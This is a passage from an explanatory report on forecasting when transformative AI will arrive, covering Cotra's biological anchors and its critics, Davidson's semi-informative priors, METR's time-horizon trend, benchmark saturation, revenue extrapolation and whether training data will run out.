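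- **Prices.** A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020. If that doubles every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in 2044.
- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the biggest national economy. In 2044 that limit is around $430 billion.

Multiplying the last two figures gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, just over the requirement, so on these assumptions a developer could first afford the training run in 2044.

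Cotra did the same with probability distributions and all six anchors. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050. In the same year, she also published a cautious and an aggressive version of the same model. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance by 2036 as 2% in the cautious version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one, and the cautious median as 2090.

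In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was a change in what she thought transformative AI had to do, which mattered more than AI's progress since her earlier forecast. She had assumed it would have to automate science in general, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the faster research would soon produce the rest. She also thought a model could learn AI research with short horizons.

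### Do brains constrain machines?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with past forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing speed and worked out when computers would match it. Yudkowsky objected that the brain and a computer use resources so differently that matching one quantity reveals very little. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when someone builds a 20-watt computer. The compute that AGI needs depends on how well people understand how to build it, and that can't be worked out from biology. Alexander compared the method to a Victorian scientist noticing that the Moon travels through space and concluding that ships will do the same once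 they are as big as the Moon.

One reply is that Moravec made an avoidable mistake by counting the compute needed to run a brain but not the far larger amount needed to train one, which Cotra included. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and gave it to a character called OpenPhil in his dialogue. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky answered that the omission looks obvious only to people who have known no AI technique except deep learning. In 1988 few people expected AI to come from enormous training runs, and a forecaster in 2020 could be just as mistaken about the methods of 2040.

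Karnofsky also defended the model by claiming less for it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but valued the report as a way of setting limits. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then AGI should come no later than the year someone can pay for it, and cleverer methods could only bring it forward. This is a reasonable use of the numbers, but Yudkowsky had a good answer to it too, which was that a latest plausible date isn't a median. Cotra used her result as a central estimate, reasoning that the model also left out possible causes of delay, such as regulation, but it is a guess whether these offset the effect of leaving out cleverer methods.

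Cotra's premises have since held up better than her date. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. As Alexander argued in February 2026, none has, and more compute has continued to produce better models fairly predictably. But Yudkowsky also said that AGI would come well before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody replaced it, and most forecasters now agree with him on timing. The biological part of the model remains untested. Progress since 2020 supports the idea that compute drives ability, but it doesn't show that 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second is the right size for AGI.

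### The input that was most wrong

Alexander made that argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which compares the model's inputs with what happened. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Crox graded a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043.

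Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but they greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI put the improvement at 200%, or threefold. Together with some smaller underestimates, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

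The date from the rough calculation for the nine-hour horizon moves by about as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it falls from 2044 to about 2032, but only without the thousandfold limit on algorithmic gains. With the limit, the gains would have run out in 2026 and the date would still be 2044. So Cotra's limit, which Alexander's review doesn't discuss, could matter as much as her growth rate. At the slow rate she assumed, the limit delayed the date by only about two years, so it would have been easy to overlook.

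The growth rate came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two or three years, because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined image test but not at transformative AI. Even the original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on her other three main ones. nostalgebraist cited this at the time as a reason for doubt, though he objected mainly to her assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

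Much of what people argued about in 2020, including how many worms there had been, had little effect on the estimate. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly moved it, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. In his 2022 guide he had also changed half a dozen inputs at once, including a tenfold cut in the most anyone would spend, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. One of his changes sped up algorithmic progress, which partly offset the others. Testing the inputs one at a time would have shown more clearly which ones the date depended on.

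Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified a related fault. Cotra gave wide ranges for the compute required but single values for the rates of progress, which made the model's forecast overconfident. It put less than a 10% chance on AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Hobbhahn's own adaptation, which used two more years of data, had a median of 2036.

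A newer objection, which is harder to fix, comes from a comment by David Schneider-Joseph that Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*. It concerns how Cotra estimated the gap between brains and machines. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have almost nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given much the same gap in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model treats the result as the requirement for 2020 and subtracts all progress after that year. Someone who had made the same comparisons in 2000 would have counted twenty more years of progress by any given date, and so would have forecast AGI earlier. Alexander, who had followed the debate closely, asked whether everyone had missed this. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the corrected date of 2030 depends partly on when Cotra happened to write her report, and its agreement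 with other current forecasts supports it less than it seems to.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson had earlier tried a method that needs no estimate of the brain at all. His "semi-informative priors" (2021) treat each year of AI research as an attempt at AGI that might succeed. Every failed year is some evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated chance falls as the failures add up. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is:

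1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Here *p* is the chance of success that someone would have given to the first year before seeing any results. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson's central choices were to start the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field, and to set *p* at 1 in 300. He based *p* on how often people had reached comparable goals, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field was pursuing, or proofs of well-known mathematical conjectures. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was therefore 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

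Other choices give different answers. Someone might start in 2012, when deep learning took off, because earlier methods had no real chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's traditional version of the rule sets *p* at 1 in 2.

| First-year chance (*p*) | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 13% |
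| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The start date matters a lot when *p* is high and hardly at all when it is low, because a few decades of failure are weak evidence against a forecast that already expected centuries of it. Laplace's value is hard to defend here because it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI by 1957. In the other rows, the answer depends mostly on the choice of *p*, which the record of past technologies narrows only to within a factor of about ten.

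Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or compute instead of by the calendar. Both have grown quickly, so this counts more attempts in the coming years and raises the estimated chance of AGI. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports his overall figures as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and about 20% by 2100. These are low compared with Cotra's, but high enough to answer someone who thinks AGI this century is too far-fetched to plan for. The method is useful mainly as a check of that kind, for people who know nothing about AI except how long researchers have been working on it.

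The calendar formula, rerun at the end of 2026 with the same start date and *p*, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. The figure has fallen since 2020 because the formula counts only the six further years without AGI. It leaves out the progress of models, which went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures in that time. Cotra's model responds only to changes in spending, prices and algorithms. It has no input for what the latest systems can do, and nobody can check how much compute AGI requires until someone has built AGI.

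## How fast are AI abilities improving, and where do the trends lead?

A forecaster can also measure how quickly AI models' abilities are changing and extend the trend. The best-known example is METR's graph of time horizons, the length of the software tasks that models can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project rated it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many people who repost the graph imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Whether the graph supports that claim depends on what METR measures.

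### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because ordinary test scores compare badly over time. A test hard enough for a 2025 model would give every 2019 model a score near zero. Human working time is a unit that suits both easy and hard tasks. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script (a small program made of typed commands). A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
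2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For the original set they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. (For times of one hour and four hours it is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.) METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.
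3. The AI model attempts each task several times, with tools for running code. A computer marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer.

The curve is a logistic one, which comes to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and METR fits *h* and *β* to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

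For example, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, which helps explain why METR reports the 50% figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred had faulty marking programs, even a perfect model would score only 98%. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such faults.

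A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually needs less time, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task doesn't lengthen a model's horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

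### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months over those years (207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240).

Growth has since been faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks left that the model failed. METR warned in May that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

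METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This rough estimate is a little slower than METR's rate, but it compares horizons measured on different tasks.

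The speed-up was gradual. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure works out to about 110 days. In January, METR (2026) remeasured the newer models on a larger set of tasks and still found an average doubling time of seven months since 2019, but an average over so many years responds slowly to a recent change.

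Some of the growth may come from the way METR measures it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for a model than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have inflated growth while the best models were passing through that range, but they had passed it by March 2025, so it doesn't explain the fast growth since.

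Another weakness is that METR treats its human timings as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the timings could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

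### A working month and a working year

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours as a milestone because it is about when a new employee starts to be useful. A model with that horizon might be able to learn its way around a job as a person does. A working year is about 2,000 hours. To get from 27 hours to either one, a forecaster counts the doublings:

- A month is 167/27 = 6.2 times as long, which is 2.6 doublings.
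- A year is 2,000/27 = 74 times as long, which is 6.2 doublings.

The dates then depend on the time each doubling takes, counting from November 2026:

| Doubling time | Period with that rate | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest estimate | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| 4.4 months | 2025 | 12 months (November 2027) | 28 months (March 2029) |
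| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, models can handle month-long tasks about a year before Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029. The projected date for year-long tasks varies by 21 months depending on the rate. An error in the starting point matters less. If today's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, models would need 1.2 more doublings, which would add about four months at the fastest rate and eight at the slowest.

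The table's precision is misleading because its figures depend on one of these rates continuing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding, extends METR's trend line to the same two milestones under the same assumption. Its error bands cover only the uncertainty from the choice of models, not from METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues expected training models to act as agents, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it.

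There is also no agreed horizon at which a model becomes AGI. Kwa and colleagues noted that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because it would succeed at tasks of any length that people can do. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so anyone using the trend to date AGI must either choose a long enough finite horizon or assume that the doubling will speed up. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

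### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, so a working-month horizon on them is little direct evidence of ability in law or management. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons on these tasks had also grown exponentially but differed widely in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, it would have to double about 6.6 times to reach today's software horizon, which would take two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one. This would delay AGI by years rather than decades, but only if progress in that field is as fast as in software.

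That is doubtful, because a computer can check the results of all METR's original tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues had partly tested this by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate. But even the messiest tasks were tidy compared with most office work. METR's newest tests include some that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people on them.

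METR's professionals were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be. To see how much this mattered, METR had outside contractors make some real repairs to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the ratio holds for longer tasks, a horizon of 27 hours measured by a newcomer's working time is 1.5 to 5.4 hours for someone who knows the software well. At the fast rate, models would need another 8 to 15 months to reach 27 hours by the insider's standard. They might also narrow the gap without improving their other skills, by learning to pick up the background as a new employee does.

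Reliability is the objection that matters most to employers, who would not keep a worker who failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In September 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's list was about three hours, although METR had added no model since May. To reach a working month at 80% reliability, models would need 21 more months at the fast rate and 41 at the slow one, which moves the date to mid-2028 or early 2030.

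Ord asked whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could arise because an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so agents fail on some short tasks more often than length alone would predict. Retrying sometimes helps. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 failed on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Even when an attempt succeeds, a user needs some way to tell which one it was.

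### What OpenAI and Google see inside

In November, the writer Ramez Naam challenged the whole trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google on how AI performs in their own work. Naam estimated that the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, compared with about 12 minutes for real tasks using OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes using Google's. The benchmark horizon was therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Comparing the same models reduced the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

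The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR never measured it. The longest horizon on METR's own list was about three hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though that list covered older models. The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. At the current rate of doubling, the agents' performance on real work inside OpenAI would be about 13 months behind the benchmark.

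Naam's finding about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and the dates in the table above would be far too early for real work. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. Critics told Naam that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. METR's tasks measure change better because they stay the same across models, but OpenAI's data come from work that somebody needed done, so a cautious forecaster should put some weight on both.

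### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. Few models have been tested on all of its roughly 40 benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Exam boards use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

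The index shows an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year since then. The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Progress may have sped up further at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on the company's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

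It is less clear that AI progress has accelerated in general. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but noted that they consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that test and could have missed a change.

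The index also has no natural unit. Nobody can say what a model could do with ten more points, or what score AGI would have, so extending the trend line predicts future scores but not when AGI will arrive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

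### Tests that models outgrow

Individual benchmarks now stay useful for a year or two at most. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

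Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. This benchmark tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

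These leaps show that a low score is poor evidence that an ability is decades away, but they give less support to the claim that AGI is close. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that benchmark designers often choose problems because current models fail at them, so scores start near zero. Scores also follow an S-shaped curve, because a test with many problems of similar difficulty can go from nearly all failures to nearly all successes after a moderate improvement in the model. After that, the test can't measure further improvement. Abilities that no benchmark covers don't appear in the scores.

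Replacing a saturated test is taking more and more work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than METR needed for its whole original set. For a model with a time horizon of one working year, timing people on the tasks would take years. The time-horizon trend may therefore become impossible to measure before it reaches the task lengths that matter most for AGI.

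### Extrapolating revenue

Measuring progress by revenue avoids some of these problems, because customers pay for work that is useful to them whether or not a computer can check it. We can extrapolate AI companies' revenue to the point where it is comparable with the world's wages, since an AI that could do nearly all work should be able to earn a large part of what people now earn for it.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July. The world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, 600 times as much. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $2.7 trillion in mid-2029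 and reach $60 trillion in spring 2032. If it only doubled every year, it would reach $60 trillion in late 2035.

Even the current figures are unreliable. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion by counting sales through partners in full, which Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) corrected. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months. Two flat months may mean little, but nine years of doubling would be extraordinary for any industry.

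The deeper weakness is that revenue depends on price as well as ability. Redwood Research found that a successful AI attempt costs about 3% as much as a human one. If competition pushed AI's price down to that level for all work, replacing $60 trillion of human labour would bring in only $1.8 trillion. Revenue that tripled every year would reach $1.8 trillion in early 2029, three years before it matched the world's wages. But AI companies could also earn that much by selling tools to people who still do the hardest parts of their jobs themselves.

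## Will training data run out?

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and developers' use of it has been growing much faster than the supply. Scaling laws imply that a hundred times more compute requires roughly ten times more text. The training sets of notable models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the text on the public web grows by at most about 10% a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually use all the useful public text, and extra compute will then bring smaller gains.

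These growth rates come from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2024. They first expected developers to have used all high-quality text by 2024, but in the revision they moved the date to about 2028.

### How much text is there?

The team, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the stock in five steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
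2. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
3. A token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these middle values gives some 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each, gave 510 trillion.
4. Much of this is junk or repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making a model much worse.
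5. A model can go through the same text several times and keep learning, which makes the stock worth up to five times its size.

Keeping a fifth of the text and using that portion three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion tokens. That is also the team's central estimate, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. A set of 10 trillion that grows 2.4-fold a year would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion by 2028, in just under four years. The team's 80% range was 2026 to 2032. A stock twice as large would last only nine or ten months longer, so errors in the estimate have a limited effect on the date. Developers' training habits matter as much. Many train smaller models on extra text because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the stock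 would last until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have lasted only until 2025.

The date in the first forecast was too early for two reasons. The team had assumed that about half of all good training text was books, papers and other curated writing, which is scarce. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work better than curated text, and that repeating text does little harm. Both findings meant that existing text could support more training.

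### Where the matter stands in 2026

Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI companies had already exhausted human-made data, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both this claim and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world had reached "peak data". Outsiders can't settle the dispute because leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. But Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the best models are trained on up to a hundred times the usual number of tokens per parameter. On the 2024 projections, a company training that way would have used up the stock of data last year.

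If training data has run out, that didn't stop pretraining from improving. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in early 2026, after more than three slow years, and a curve Kaplan published for Anthropic's models is also falling.

OpenAI's slow years, and the fast ones that followed, may have had a cause other than the supply of data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to show how much of the gain came from bigger runs. The test text was also OpenAI's own code, and substitutes for human writing work best for code. So the figures are good evidence against a halt, but they don't establish that text is still plentiful.

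A shortage of training data probably won't stop AI progress. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that limits on the amount and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. More good text would have sped up progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning compensated for the shortage.

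A shortage could still become more damaging, because better data has been important to pretraining. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer ones drew on the whole web, and some used a trained filter to choose the most useful pages.

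Developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of data forever by filtering it. But the largest models in this experiment used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, and Patel and Han suspect that big models benefit less from filtering because they have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also point out that many improvements to training recipes make huge training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't capture.

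### Stretching the stock

A company with no new text could still train a larger model on the old text. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, with 300 trillion tokens and the matching 15 trillion parameters, the model's limited size adds 0.0126 to the loss and the limited text adds 0.0106. Adding parameters could at most remove the first of these. That would lower the loss about as much as increasing compute 80-fold with text growing alongside, which is close to the hundredfold limit that Villalobos and colleagues give. It would take much more than 80 times the compute, however, because enlarging only the model uses compute inefficiently.

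Other sources of data would also delay the shortage, but not by much. The team counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, which puts the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. Even if a model learned as much from all of that as from good text, it would add only about two years at the old growth rate. Social media and private messages might add another year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold them. Scientific data such as genomes is far more abundant, though nobody has shown that it would help a language model much.

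Text is scarcer in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Better learning methods would also let models learn more from the available data. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a shortage would delay developers only until they invented such methods, since people learn from far less data than models do. The human example shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how long the delay would be.

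### Data that models write themselves

OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. To get twice as much from people, a company would have to hire 10 million of them to type eight hours a day, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Text written by models is much cheaper, but its quality is a problem.

In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models can get worse when they are trained on text generated by earlier models, an effect they called *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then trained the next copy of the model on those continuations, and repeated this for several generations. When each generation learned only from the one before, it became steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia text.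 By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a tenth of the original articles in the training data made the decline much smaller.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If a model uses a word once in every thousand words on average, a thousand-word sample of its writing has a 37% chance of not containing that word. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can its successors. Mistakes also build up, because each model is trained on the previous one's errors as if they were correct.

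Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that small models trained on earlier models' output got worse when that output replaced the earlier text, but not when it was added to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow with every generation, while adding to it keeps the error below about 1.6 times its initial level. AI companies have no reason to delete their human-written text, so the extreme form of collapse is unlikely. A milder problem is that AI-written pages are filling the web, as 姚 warns in *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. That makes new web text less valuable but leaves the older archives intact.

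Data can be safe to add without teaching the model anything new. To teach it something new, developers use the same kind of loop as in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts, a program checks them, and the next model trains only on those that pass.

Checking a model's solutions before training on them adds information that the model didn't have. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in five attempts. A new model trained to copy all of those attempts would be no better. A perfect check removes the wrong solutions, so the new training set is more accurate than the model that wrote it. Even if the check wrongly passes 5% of the failures, 83% of the solutions in the set are correct.

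Hard problems need a much stricter check. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the check passes 1% of the failures, about ten wrong solutions get through for every right one. A proof checker makes almost no such mistakes, so training on the solutions it passes can take a model well beyond anything in its human-written data. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems without human solutions to copy. An AI judge of essays or business plans makes far more mistakes, and the next model will learn whatever the judge wrongly approves. A check also doesn't preserve variety, since a model can keep passing with the same method. Mixing in human-written data helps with that.

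### Skills that nobody has written down

The harder worry is that the available data is the wrong kind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the web contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the exception, because the code is the work. Training a model on text about other jobs is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's example is Claude, which writes well about the board game Dominion but plays it badly.

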